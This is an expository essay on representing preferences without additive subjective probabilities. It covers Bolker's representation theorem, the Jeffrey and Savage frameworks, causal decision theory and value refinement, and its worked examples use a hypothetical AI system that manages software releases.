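# Representing an AI system's uncertain preferences without additive subjective probabilities

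## What does it mean to represent an agent's preferences with numbers?

Decision theory usually uses two sets of numbers to describe an agent that faces uncertainty, whether the agent is a person, a company or a piece of software. Utilities represent how good each possible result would be, and probabilities represent how likely each one is. Probabilities are additive, meaning that the probability that one of two mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. An observer can't see these numbers and can at best see how the agent ranks its options. Decision theorists therefore have to work out which rankings can be represented by such numbers, how precisely a ranking determines them, and whether the numbers for uncertainty need to be additive.

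Take an AI system that manages software releases and ranks "the patch is shipped" above "the patch is delayed". It is unsure what either would bring. A shipped patch may work or may break something, and a delayed patch leaves open a hole that an attacker may or may not find. These numbers would produce the ranking:

| Possibility | Probability | Utility | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
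| Shipped, works | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Shipped, breaks something | 0.1 | −20 | −2 |
| Delayed, no attack | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Delayed, attack | 0.1 | −30 | −3 |

If the patch ships, the chance that it works is 0.5/0.6, or five in six, and the average utility is 5/6 × 10 + 1/6 × (−20) = 5. The same sum for delay gives −7.5. Shipping comes out ahead, as it should. But an observer who knew only this one comparison could just as well write 1 for shipping and 0 for delay, and the table would then be mostly invention. (The table also gives the system's own action a probability, 0.6 for shipping. That looks odd for something the system decides, and the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, which ranks acts instead of propositions, does without it.)

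### Propositions, rankings and measures

A proposition, or event, is something that may be true or false. Decision theorists treat it as the set of possibilities in which it is true, so "the patch is shipped" is the set of the first two rows. "Not" gives the complement of a set, "or" the union of two sets, and "and" their overlap. A Boolean algebra is a collection of propositions that contains the "not" of each member and the "or" of any two. Four possibilities yield an algebra of 2⁴ = 16 propositions, including the impossible one (no rows) and the certain one (all four).

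Treating the four rows as indivisible is a simplification. In *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, Broome (1990) gives the example of the proposition that he has a refreshing swim with friends. It splits into swimming with cramp and swimming without, and swimming with cramp splits again according to whether he drowns. In the theory he describes, every proposition that could be true splits further in this way. Mathematicians call an algebra of propositions with this property atomless.

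A preference relation is the agent's ranking of propositions as better, worse or equally good. With the numbers above, the system ranks "shipped" (5) over the certain proposition (0), and the certain proposition over "delayed" (−7.5). The ranking covers 15 of the 16 propositions, leaving out the impossible one. A likelihood ranking orders propositions as more, less or equally likely, also without numbers. The two rankings can disagree. For example, "delayed" is more likely than "delayed, no attack" (0.4 against 0.3) but worse.

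A measure is an additive function on events, which means that its value for the union of two events that cannot both happen is the sum of their values. Counting rows is a measure, with 2 for "shipped", 2 for "delayed" and 4 for their union. An additive probability is a measure that is never negative and gives the certain event the value 1. In the table, "shipped" has probability 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. A signed measure may take negative values. The one in the last column gives 5 − 2 = 3 to "shipped", 0 − 3 = −3 to "delayed", and 0 to the certain event.

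### Existence and uniqueness

A representation theorem shows that numbers combined by a stated rule can reproduce any ranking that meets stated conditions. The simplest one concerns a finite list of options and has two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Numbers that reproduce the ranking exist exactly when both conditions hold.

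The proof assigns each option the number of options, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If the system ranks shipping the patch over delaying it, and delaying it over cancelling it, the options get 3, 2 and 1. If it also ranked cancelling over shipping, no numbers could represent its preferences, because shipping's number would have to be both higher and lower than cancelling's.

Even these conditions have critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. The "money pump" argument supports transitivity. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, it will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with the item it started with and less money.

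A theorem of this kind establishes that some numbers fit the agent's preferences. A uniqueness theorem establishes which other numbers fit equally well. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) treats existence and uniqueness as the two fundamental problems for any kind of measurement, in physics as much as in psychology. For the three options above, only the order of the numbers matters, so 100, 7 and −4 fit as well as 3, 2 and 1.

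Physical scales differ in how much they leave us to choose. A count of people in a room leaves nothing to choose. Distance leaves the unit open, but ratios are the same in every unit, so "twice as far" is true in miles if it is true in kilometres. Ordinary temperature leaves both the unit and the zero open, so ratios depend on the scale. A reading of 20 °C is twice a reading of 10 °C, but in Fahrenheit the readings are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. Comparisons of differences still hold on both scales. The step from 10 to 20 °C equals the step from 20 to 30 °C, and both are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. A reading gives information about the world only in those respects in which all the permitted scales agree. The same test applies to any probability or utility that a theorist derives from an agent's preferences.

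Averaging utilities requires more information than their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one gamble offers prizes with utilities 2 and 4 at even chances, and another offers 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. If the numbers represent only the order of the prizes, we can replace the 5 with 10 because the order stays the same, but the second gamble then averages 5 and ranks above the first. A theory that averages utilities therefore needs a scale like temperature, on which the sizes of the gaps are meaningful.

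To obtain a cardinal utility function, theorists use preferences over lotteries. In another example from the same entry, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, Bangkok must have utility 4. On both scales, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 which conditions on preferences between lotteries guarantee such a utility function.

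### The standard model

The lottery in that example came with its chances stated. Nobody tells the release system how likely an attack is, so here the probabilities have to come out of the agent's preferences along with the utilities. The standard model combines the two in one formula. For a proposition A that can come true in the ways w₁, …, wₙ,

EU(A) = P(w₁ | A) · u(w₁) + … + P(wₙ | A) · u(wₙ)

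Here u(w₁) is the utility of the first way, and P(w₁ | A) is its probability given A, which is P(w₁) divided by P(A). The agent ranks A above B exactly when EU(A) is larger than EU(B). Savage's version has the same form but weights utilities by the unconditional probabilities of states of the world.

A preference depends on both belief and desire, so it is hard to infer either from the preference alone. A system that ships the patch may think a breakage unlikely, or it may think one quite likely and not mind much. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley 2004) reconstructs how Frank Ramsey separated the two in a 1926 essay. Ramsey starts from a proposition whose truth doesn't matter to the agent in itself, such as whether there is a dust storm on Mars. Suppose the agent prefers sun to snow but is indifferent between "sun if there is a storm, snow if not" and "snow if there is a storm, sun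 if not". Given the formula, the agent must then consider the storm exactly as likely as not.

Ramsey uses one even chance to find the midpoint in value between any two prospects, then the midpoints of the halves, and so builds a scale of desirability. He then uses this scale to derive the agent's probabilities for other propositions. Suppose X has value 10, Y has value 0, and the agent is indifferent between "X if P, Y if not" and a prospect of value 7. Then its degree of belief in P is (7 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0.7.

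The method assumes the formula, and Bradley is clear that Ramsey offered little argument for it. Ramsey was showing how to measure belief if agents weigh consequences by their probabilities. For an agent that weighs them some other way, the division would still give 0.7, but it would be hard to say what that number measured.

The dispute over additive probability is mostly about P rather than u. An agent's preferences might fit the formula with one P, with many, or with none.

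### Three meanings of "no additive probability"

People who say that preferences have no additive probability behind them can mean quite different things, which are easy to confuse.

They may mean that the function that represents the preferences is not additive. This is true of desirability, which is the expected utility of a proposition on the supposition that it is true. "Shipped" has desirability 5 and "delayed" has −7.5, but "shipped or delayed" has their probability-weighted average, 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−7.5) = 0, and not their sum, −2.5. Ethan Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* writes desirability as the quotient value(A)/prob(A), where value is the signed measure in the last column of the table, and proves which rankings of propositions have this form. For "shipped", the quotient is 3/0.6 = 5. Both value and prob are additive, and prob is an ordinary probability,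 so a non-additive desirability is no evidence that the agent lacks additive probabilities.

A different claim is that additive probabilities fit the preferences, but that the preferences do not single one out. The release system's ranking is a case in point, since these numbers fit it too:

| Possibility | Probability | Utility | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped, works | 0.6 | 8.33 | 5 |
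| Shipped, breaks something | 0.06 | −33.33 | −2 |
| Delayed, no attack | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Delayed, attack | 0.04 | −75 | −3 |

Each new probability is the old one plus 0.02 times the last column, and each new utility is the value that leaves the last column unchanged. A proposition that had desirability d now has desirability d/(1 + 0.02d). This expression increases with d over the range from −30 to 10, so all 15 propositions keep their places in the preference ranking. But the chance of an attack if the patch is delayed has fallen from 25% to about 12%. The likelihood ranking has changed too, because a breakage and an attack were equally likely in the first table, but a breakage is more likely in the second.

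*Notes to Decision Theory* (Steele and Stefánsson 2020) points out that two probability functions on an infinite domain are identical if they put all propositions in the same order. So whenever preferences don't determine a unique probability function, they must also leave some comparisons of likelihood open. Broome attributes this indeterminacy to the preferences used as data. Savage's theory uses preferences over artificial gambles that attach any outcome to any event, and this richer ranking fixes the probability function. A ranking of propositions usually fixes it only in part because it contains no such gambles.

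The most radical claim is that no additive probability fits the agent's judgements. Suppose a monitoring system considers three events that exclude one another: an outage, a data leak and a false alarm. It judges the outage likelier than the leak, but "leak or false alarm" likelier than "outage or false alarm". No additive probability can reproduce these judgements, because adding the probability of a false alarm to both sides of an inequality cannot reverse it. The system breaks a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a requirement on a likelihood ranking, along with completeness, transitivity and the rule that no event is less likely than the impossible one. The encyclopedia adds that a ranking can meet all these requirements and still fit no probability, so Savage also had to assume, in effect, that there are events of arbitrarily small probability.

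Additive numbers cannot reproduce this likelihood ranking, but a capacity can. A capacity is a function that never falls when an event is enlarged, but its values need not add up. One that fits the ranking assigns 0.3 to the outage, 0.2 each to the leak and the false alarm, 0.4 to "outage or false alarm", and 0.5 to "leak or false alarm".

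## Why rank propositions rather than acts?

An observer who wants to recover probabilities from an agent's preferences first has to decide what the agent ranks. Agents rank acts in Savage's theory and propositions in the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which Bolker supplied the axioms. Savage's ranking determines a unique probability, but it has to include acts that nobody could perform.

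### Savage's states, consequences and acts

Savage starts with a set of states, which describe everything outside the agent's control, and a set of consequences, which are what the agent cares about. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Suppose the release system distinguishes two states (someone is attacking, or nobody is) and three consequences (the service runs, goes down, or leaks data). There are then 3² = 9 acts. One of them leaks data if nobody is attacking and keeps the service running if somebody is. With ten states and ten consequences, there are ten billion acts, and Savage's theorem assumes that the agent ranks all of them. Decision theorists call this the rectangular field assumption.

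Broome gives the example of an act that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. A coin toss can't determine the weather, so a person who ranks this act has to imagine a world in which it does. Ramsey's method has the same problem, since a dust storm on Mars doesn't determine whether we get sun or snow here.

Savage needs these strange acts to measure belief because, much like Ramsey, he tests whether two events are equally likely by swapping the outcomes attached to them.

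Savage may not need all of these acts, though. Steele and Stefánsson note that Richard Bradley obtained a similar result in 2007 without the rectangular field assumption, by adding structure to the set of prospects. Savage also assumes that for every consequence there is a "constant act" that produces it in every state. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu get essentially his result with two constant acts in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (2018).

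Broome also doubts that consequences can be separated from beliefs. Savage's own example of a consequence is a refreshing swim with friends, but its value to the swimmer depends on how likely cramp is. Broome grants that people can often separate the two well enough in practice, and that complete possible worlds might qualify as consequences. But he doesn't want a theory to take the separation for granted.

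### One algebra for everything

In Jeffrey's theory, "the coin lands heads", "tomorrow is fine" and "I toss the coin" are all propositions in the same Boolean algebra. The agent combines them with "or", and each proposition's own probability is then conditioned on the combination.

Suppose fine weather has probability 0.6, rain has probability 0.2, and a fair coin is tossed that has no influence on the weather. Savage's act "fine if heads, rain if tails" gives even chances of fine weather and rain. The nearest proposition is "heads and fine, or tails and rain". Its two parts have probabilities 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so if it is true, the chance of fine weather is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, the same as if "fine or rain" is true. If fine weather has utility 10 and rain has utility 0, the act is worth 5 and the proposition 7.5.

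Agents in this theory keep their actual beliefs about what causes what. According to Broome, Jeffrey regarded this as the theory's main advantage. The drawback is that an agent's preferences may not determine a unique set of probabilities, as the two release tables illustrated.

### An agent that is part of its world

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends Jeffrey's framework on the ground that an agent is a physical system like any other. On this view, the agent's model of the world should satisfy richness and austerity. A rich model includes every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, even those about itself, such as "I will ship the patch". An austere model includes only events the agent thinks possible.

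In Savage's framework, acts are functions, not events, so "I choose this act" never receives a probability. The agent also has to rank acts it thinks absurd, such as one that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. In Jeffrey's algebra, the agent's own acts are propositions like any others, and the agent can leave out whatever it considers impossible.

One reader of the post replied that Savage's framework can be rich too if we broaden "state" to include facts about the agent. That seems right, but it makes the austerity problem worse. If states include the agent's choices, the agent has to consider what one act would bring about in a state where it chooses a different act.

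A proposition can have probability zero without being impossible. If a physical constant could take any value in a range, each exact value may have probability zero, even though one of them is the true value. Jeffrey's framework excludes such propositions because Bolker's averaging condition rules out probability zero for anything the agent ranks. The agent can still consider whether the constant lies in some narrow interval.

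Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent can have probabilities for acts it is still considering. Steele and Stefánsson cite Isaac Levi, who thinks such probabilities make no sense, and James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who defend them. Elliott argues in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* that such probabilities are possible, and that this is a problem for anyone who uses Savage's theorem to define degrees of belief. If he is right, the agent has beliefs about its own acts that a probability over states leaves out.

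Even so, an agent may find no stable probability for its own acts. Suppose someone picks one of two envelopes on each of seven days, forgets each pick, and has no way to choose at random. Each day one envelope contains $100. A coin toss decides which one on the first day, and after that the organiser puts the money in whichever envelope the person didn't pick the day before. If the person expects to pick the first envelope every day, the chance that today's money is in it is only 1 in 14, which is a reason to pick the second. But if they expect to pick the second every day, the same reasoning favours the first. Richness lets the model include beliefs about the agent's own acts, but doesn't guarantee that a consistent set of those beliefs exists.

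### Utility without complete worlds

Complete possible worlds were Broome's best candidate for consequences whose value doesn't depend on belief. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) argues against building preferences on such worlds. He criticizes a view he calls reductive utility, which holds that a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, that a rational agent's preferences come from a utility function on worlds, and that a computer could calculate that function to any desired accuracy.

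One difficulty is that people care about things like beauty and consciousness, which don't appear in a list of particle positions. The utility function would have to detect them from the physical description alone.

Demski's main example is a simple-looking utility function that no program can compute. You get 10 for pushing a button on any day, and −10 if you never push it. Each world can be written as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the push and 0 on every other day. A program can read the string until it finds a 1 and then output 10. On the string of all zeros it runs forever, because however many zeros it has read, a 1 could still come.

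Jeffrey's framework lets the agent assign desirabilities to events directly. In an atomless algebra every possible proposition splits further, so there are no complete worlds to evaluate. Demski has the agent start with probability 1/2 that it never pushes the button and divide the other half over the days as 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. After n days without a push, the probability that it will ever push is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). The desirability of its situation starts at 0 and falls to −3.3, −6 and −7.8 over the first three days. The agent can do this arithmetic every day without ever evaluating an endless string. (It would of course push the button at once, since that is worth 10.)

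In a review published with the post, the reviewer accepts that the problem of ontology is real, because an agent needs preferences about things like human welfare before it knows what the universe is made of. But the reviewer thinks the framework "only offers some hint of a solution at best". In the reviewer's view, a full solution would specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how desirabilities change with observation, then prove something useful about the result. The reviewer also thinks one can solve the problem and keep a utility function, and cites infra-Bayesian physicalism, which replaces ordinary expected values with a different kind.

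The reviewer also gives a counterexample about computability. Suppose a computer program is chosen at random, and the button gets pushed on day n if and only if the program halts after n steps. Anyone can simulate this process day by day. But the probability that the button ever gets pushed is the probability that a random program halts, which no computer can calculate, so moving from worlds to events doesn't help in this case.

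The reviewer seems right that ranking propositions is only a start, and that the hard part is how an agent forms them and revises their value. Demski partly agrees. His preferred version relies on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities that improve over time to claims a computer can't yet prove or refute. He concedes that such an agent could put off pushing the button forever while believing that it will push it. His case also doesn't challenge additive probability.

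### The twin prisoners' dilemma

The best-known objection to Jeffrey's theory concerns what it recommends. Broome illustrates it with a game between you and a twin who thinks very much as you do. Each pair gives your payoff first and your twin's second:

| | Twin acts nice | Twin acts nasty |
|---|---|---|
| You act nice | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| You act nasty | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose you care only about your own payoff and think there is a 90% chance that your twin does whatever you do. Acting nice then has desirability 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and acting nasty has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Acting nice ranks higher whenever the chance of a match exceeds 7/11, or about 64%.

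But whatever your twin does, you get more by acting nasty (7 instead of 5, or 1 instead of 0). Acting nice is evidence that your twin will act nice, but it doesn't cause your twin to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperation here "auspicious but not efficacious". Broome finds the same structure in ordinary cases, such as deciding whether to join a union when people like you face the same choice.

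He replies by treating Jeffrey's theory as a theory of valuation. He thinks that you ought to act nasty, but that it would still be better for you if you acted nice. If you learned that you were going to act nice, you would have reason to be pleased, because your twin would probably do the same. Desirability measures how good that news is. This saves the theory but makes it harder to infer desirabilities from choices, since an agent could rank "I act nice" higher as news and still act nasty.

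Other philosophers keep Jeffrey's propositions and change the decision rule. James Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the causal rule as

U(A) = P(K₁) · u(A, K₁) + P(K₂) · u(A, K₂) + …

Each K is a hypothesis about how what the agent cares about depends on its acts. In the twin case, K₁ is that your twin acts nice whatever you do, and K₂ is that your twin acts nasty whatever you do. If K₁ has probability p, acting nice is worth 5p and acting nasty is worth 7p + (1 − p) = 1 + 6p. Acting nasty is therefore worth 1 + p more, whatever p is. Jeffrey's rule differs only in using P(K₁ | A) instead of P(K₁). Acts and hypotheses are both propositions, so the same algebra accommodates both rules. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* accordingly separates the framework from the rule.

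But the causal rule needs more information than a ranking of propositions provides. Suppose there are two acts and two hypotheses, with all four combinations equally likely. Act A has utility 3 under K₁ and −3 under K₂, and act B has utility 0 under both, so the causal rule gives each act a value of 0. If we adjust the numbers as in the second release table, adding 0.1 times probability × utility to each probability, the preference ranking stays the same, but the causal value of A drops to about −0.49 while that of B stays at 0. An observer who knew only the ranking therefore couldn't tell whether the causal rule favours B.

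In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce proves a representation theorem that covers both Jeffrey's theory and causal decision theory. He obtains unique probabilities and utilities by using the agent's comparative judgements of likelihood as well as its preferences.

### Agents that refine their values

Because every proposition in Jeffrey's algebra can be split into more specific ones, the framework also suits agents that haven't finished working out what they want. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, use it to ask when an agent should think harder about its values before it acts. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange they have found. They first understand "divide the orange" as a plain split, then notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

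In London and Mohseni's model, refining an act means splitting it into two more specific acts. The agent doesn't yet know what values it will give them, but it must not expect the refinement to raise or lower the average. They call this requirement the refinement reflection principle. They also assume the agent thinks the two new acts might differ in value. From these assumptions they prove that refining the agent's best act has positive expected value if refining uses no resources.

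The proof relies on the fact that the larger of two unequal numbers exceeds any average of them. Suppose an agent values an act at 4 and considers two versions of it equally likely. The agent thinks there is an even chance that both versions are worth 4 and an even chance that one is worth 7 and the other 1. The average is 4 either way, but after refining the act, the agent can choose the better version and expects 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.5. Refinement is therefore worth up to 1.5 in time and effort. When each further refinement brings less than the last, the agent should stop once the expected gain no longer justifies the time and effort.

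The result holds only if the agent can choose between the versions. The release system can split "ship the patch" into "ship it and it works" and "ship it and it breaks something", but it can't choose which of these happens. It could choose between the versions if they were "ship tonight" and "ship on Monday".

London and Mohseni extend the result to conflicts. In a bargaining model where each side turns out to value only the part that the other doesn't want, both payoffs double. They also show that refinement can be expected to create mutual gains in a game where one player's gain was the other's loss, unless the players are certain that the game will stay that way, as in chess or poker. These results about games assume common knowledge between the players.

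London and Mohseni treat the agent's utility scale as fixed apart from its zero and unit. Bolker's theorem, as Broome states it, usually allows more freedom, so they have to take one probability function and one utility function as given. They chose Jeffrey's framework because it already contains every finer description of an act, and they suspect that similar results hold in Savage's.

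## When does a ranking of propositions come from a quotient of two measures?

London and Mohseni take a probability and a utility function as given, but an observer who has only an agent's ranking of propositions must first find out whether any such functions fit it. Ethan Bolker worked out sufficient conditions for this in his 1965 Harvard dissertation. He published the mathematics in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and interpreted it for decision theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). He had originally hoped to prove theorems about the algebras that physicists use in quantum mechanics, but admits that he never came close.

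In *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978), Jeffrey writes that Bolker's theorem came before his own book on the subject and made it possible. He compares its role to that of Otto Hölder's theorem in measuring quantities such as length. Desirability needs its own theorem because joining two incompatible propositions with "or" averages their desirabilities, whereas laying two rods end to end adds their lengths.

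### The conditions and the conclusion

The theorem applies to a Boolean algebra that is atomless and complete. A complete algebra contains the "or" of any collection of its members, even an infinite collection. (This is a different condition from the completeness of a ranking.) The agent ranks every proposition in the algebra except the impossible one, and its ranking meets four conditions:

- Ordering: the ranking is complete and transitive.
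- Continuity: suppose a sequence of propositions widens or narrows step by step towards A, and A ranks strictly between B and C. Then from some step onwards, every proposition in the sequence also ranks strictly between B and C.
- Averaging: suppose A and B are incompatible. If A ranks above B, then "A or B" ranks below A and above B. If A and B rank equally, "A or B" ranks equally with both.
- Impartiality: suppose A, B and C are incompatible with one another, A and B rank equally, and C ranks differently. If "A or C" ranks equally with "B or C", then "A or D" ranks equally with "B or D" for every D that is incompatible with A and B.

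Bolker proved that for any such ranking there is a probability P and a signed measure N such that A ranks at least as high as B exactly when

N(A)/P(A) ≥ N(B)/P(B)

Bolker calls the measure N "value". It is the probability-weighted utility in the last column of the release tables. The quotient N(A)/P(A) is the desirability of A, written U(A). The theorem guarantees that at least one pair of P and N fits the ranking, and usually many pairs do.

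### Why the quotient averages

Take two incompatible propositions A and B. Because N and P are both additive,

U(A or B) = (N(A) + N(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

Since N(A) is P(A) · U(A), and likewise for B, this equals

(P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

The result is a weighted average of the two desirabilities, with weights P(A)/(P(A) + P(B)) and P(B)/(P(A) + P(B)). These are the probabilities of A and of B given that one of them is true. If both weights are positive and the desirabilities differ, the average lies strictly between them, as the averaging condition requires.

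*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* illustrates the condition with two museums in Los Angeles. If you prefer the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty Museum, the prospect of visiting one or the other should rank between them. "One or the other" here means only that you will end up at one of them, not that you can choose which. Being able to choose would be worth at least as much as visiting the museum you prefer.

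Averaging is also weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, which many critics reject. Independence implies, among other things, that a lottery between two prizes ranks between those prizes whatever the odds. Broome points out that propositions in Bolker's theory keep their own probabilities, so the agent never has to rank mixtures at arbitrary odds.

One reader of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* asked why we should use Bolker's assumptions when we could add the averaging formula to the usual axioms of probability. Adding the formula works for someone who already has numbers for belief and desire and wants to know how they should be related, but it doesn't help an observer who has only a ranking and wants to know whether such numbers exist.

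### When the agent has a single goal

Suppose the release system has one goal G, that the service keeps running, and assigns utility 1 if it meets the goal and 0 if it doesn't. Then N(A) is the probability that A and G are both true, so

U(A) = P(A and G) / P(A) = P(G | A)

The system ranks propositions by desirability, where the desirability of A is the conditional probability of the goal given A. In the first release table, the service keeps running if the patch works or if a delay brings no attack. "Shipped" has desirability 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and "delayed" has 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The certain proposition has their weighted average, 0.8.

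These desirabilities are conditional probabilities, but they aren't additive over propositions, since 0.83 and 0.75 sum to more than 1. A conditional probability is additive in the event whose probability we want. For example, if the patch ships, the chance that the service keeps running and the chance that it stops sum to 1. When we hold the goal fixed and vary the condition, the probability given either of two incompatible conditions is a weighted average of the probabilities given each.

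### A test for equal probability

Impartiality is harder to grasp than averaging. Consider three incompatible propositions and two of their combinations:

| Proposition | P | N | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| A or C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B or C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The agent ranks A and B equally, but ranks "A or C" above "B or C". B is more probable than A, so B pulls the average further from 1 towards 0. An observer who sees only the ranking can therefore tell that A and B differ in probability.

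The result is the same for any choice of C that differs in rank from A and B. If C also had desirability 0, every combination would have desirability 0 whatever the probabilities were. Let D be a fourth proposition with probability 0.1 and desirability −1. Then "A or D" has desirability −0.1/0.3, or about −0.33, and "B or D" has −0.1/0.4 = −0.25. This time the combination with B ranks higher, because B is more probable than A and so pulls the average closer to 0. Both comparisons therefore indicate that B is more probable. If A and B each had probability 0.2, "A or C" would tie with "B or C", and "A or D" would tie with "B or D".

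Impartiality requires the ranking itself to agree in this way. Without it, A and B could come out equally probable when compared using C but unequally probable when compared using D, so no single number could serve as the probability of A. Some rankings that satisfy averaging behave this way and need a more general representation.

An observer with a reliable test for equal probability can also measure ratios of probabilities. In *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey derives these ratios, starting with propositions that the agent ranks equally. In the example, the observer could look for a way to split A into two parts and B into three so that all five parts rank equally and pass the test for equal probability. The probabilities of A and B would then be in the ratio 2 to 3.

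The atomless algebra matters here because the parts have to exist. Bolker's 1966 paper cites a 1940 theorem by Aleksei Lyapunov, which implies that if P and N are atomless, every proposition can be split into two halves with equal probability and equal N, and therefore equal desirability. The paper also cites an article on how to cut a cake fairly, a problem with the same mathematics. Even if two people have different tastes, a cake can be divided in two so that each of them considers the pieces equal.

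### How the proof works

Bolker explains his proof with a function that he named after Jeffrey. For every number x and proposition A,

jeffrey(x, A) = x · P(A) − N(A)

This equals P(A) · (x − U(A)), so it is negative when x is below the desirability of A, zero when the two are equal, and positive when x is above. In the table, the function is 0.2x for A and 0.2x − 0.2 for C. For "A or C" it is their sum, 0.4x − 0.2, which is zero at x = 0.5, the desirability of "A or C".

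For a fixed x, the function is a signed measure, so its values add up over incompatible propositions. For a fixed A, it rises with x and crosses zero exactly once. With any function that has these two properties, if we rank propositions by the value of x at which the function crosses zero, the ranking averages.

Bolker works in the other direction, starting with a ranking that satisfies averaging and continuity and proving that some function with the two properties reproduces it. At that stage, the function might depend on x in a complicated way, and it may not be a quotient of two measures P and N.

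Each value of x gives one measure, and Bolker shows that the ranking is impartial exactly when all these measures are combinations of the same two. In the formula above, the measure for x = 0 is −N, the measure for x = 1 is P − N, and the measure for x = 0.5 is half of one plus half of the other. Impartiality therefore lets Bolker recover a probability P and a signed measure N such that the crossing points are the quotients N/P.

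### What averaging and continuity exclude

Averaging implies that no possible proposition has probability zero. Suppose A ranks above B but P(B) = 0. In the formula for U(A or B), B has weight 0 and A has weight 1, so "A or B" is as desirable as A, but averaging requires it to rank strictly below A. According to Broome, averaging excludes infinite values of N for a similar reason. No outcome can be so terrible that "this outcome or a mild inconvenience" is exactly as bad as the outcome itself.

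Bolker's defence, as Broome reports it, is that an agent can leave out of its algebra whatever it assigns probability zero. Another way to do this is to treat two propositions as the same if they differ only by an event of probability zero. For a spinner that can stop in any direction, we can let the propositions be regions of the dial and ignore differences of single directions. The result is a complete atomless algebra, in which every remaining region has positive probability and divides into smaller ones. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* notes that Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its standard axioms, favoured algebras of this kind. He set out the approach in a 1948 paper that Jeffrey translated as *Complete metric Boolean Algebras* (1995).

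Broome accepts Bolker's defence for a single agent but sees a difficulty when several agents rank the same propositions. They must then all assign probability zero to the same propositions, which is a substantial assumption about their beliefs.

A single agent also runs into a problem when it makes up its mind. Once the release system is certain that it will ship the patch, "delayed" has probability zero and no longer has a desirability. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, objects that someone who has settled on one act should still be able to say which rejected act was next best. He therefore replaces ordinary probabilities with functions that take conditional probability as basic. These functions can define the probability of an attack given a delay even if the delay has probability zero.

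Continuity excludes agents that give one concern absolute priority over another. For example, a release system might rank propositions by the chance of a data leak and consider other factors only to break ties. This ranking can satisfy ordering, averaging and impartiality. If "ship tonight" and "ship on Monday" carry the same risk of a leak, the system might prefer tonight because it costs less. But widening "ship tonight" to include a possibility in which data leaks moves it below "ship on Monday", however small that possibility is. Continuity requires the widened proposition to stay above "ship on Monday" when the added possibility is small enough.

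A system designed to put safety strictly first would have preferences like these, and no single scale of desirability could fully reproduce them. One response is to extend the number system. *Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities* (1978) draws on an extension of the real numbers that contains infinitely small quantities, and looks for conditions that are necessary as well as sufficient.

### Does impartiality presuppose expected utility?

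Broome calls the impartiality condition "unsatisfactory in one respect". The rationale for the condition is that the combinations with C tie exactly when A and B are equally probable. This holds because a combination's desirability is a probability-weighted average, which is what the theorem is supposed to establish. So someone who doesn't already accept expected utility theory has no obvious reason to accept the condition.

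Broome adds that Savage's theory has the same problem. Savage's fourth postulate requires his swapping test for equal likelihood to give the same result whatever the prizes are. If the test uses $10 for rain and nothing for snow, replacing the $10 with a holiday must not change the result. But the test makes sense only if the agent weighs prizes by the probabilities of the events. He concludes that impartiality is "neither more nor less unsatisfactory" than Savage's postulate.

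Broome is right about the usual explanation, but a weaker assumption would also support impartiality. Suppose the rank of "A or C" depends only on how good and how likely A and C are, and moves towards A as A becomes more likely. Then, for any C, replacing A with an equally good B can change the rank only if A and B differ in likelihood. This argument doesn't require the agent to multiply utilities by probabilities, but it does require the agent to have judgements of likelihood already, so a theorist who wants to construct belief entirely out of preference can't use it.

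Joyce thinks that trying to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of rational desire is a mistake anyway, because it leads theorists to place excessive demands on preferences.

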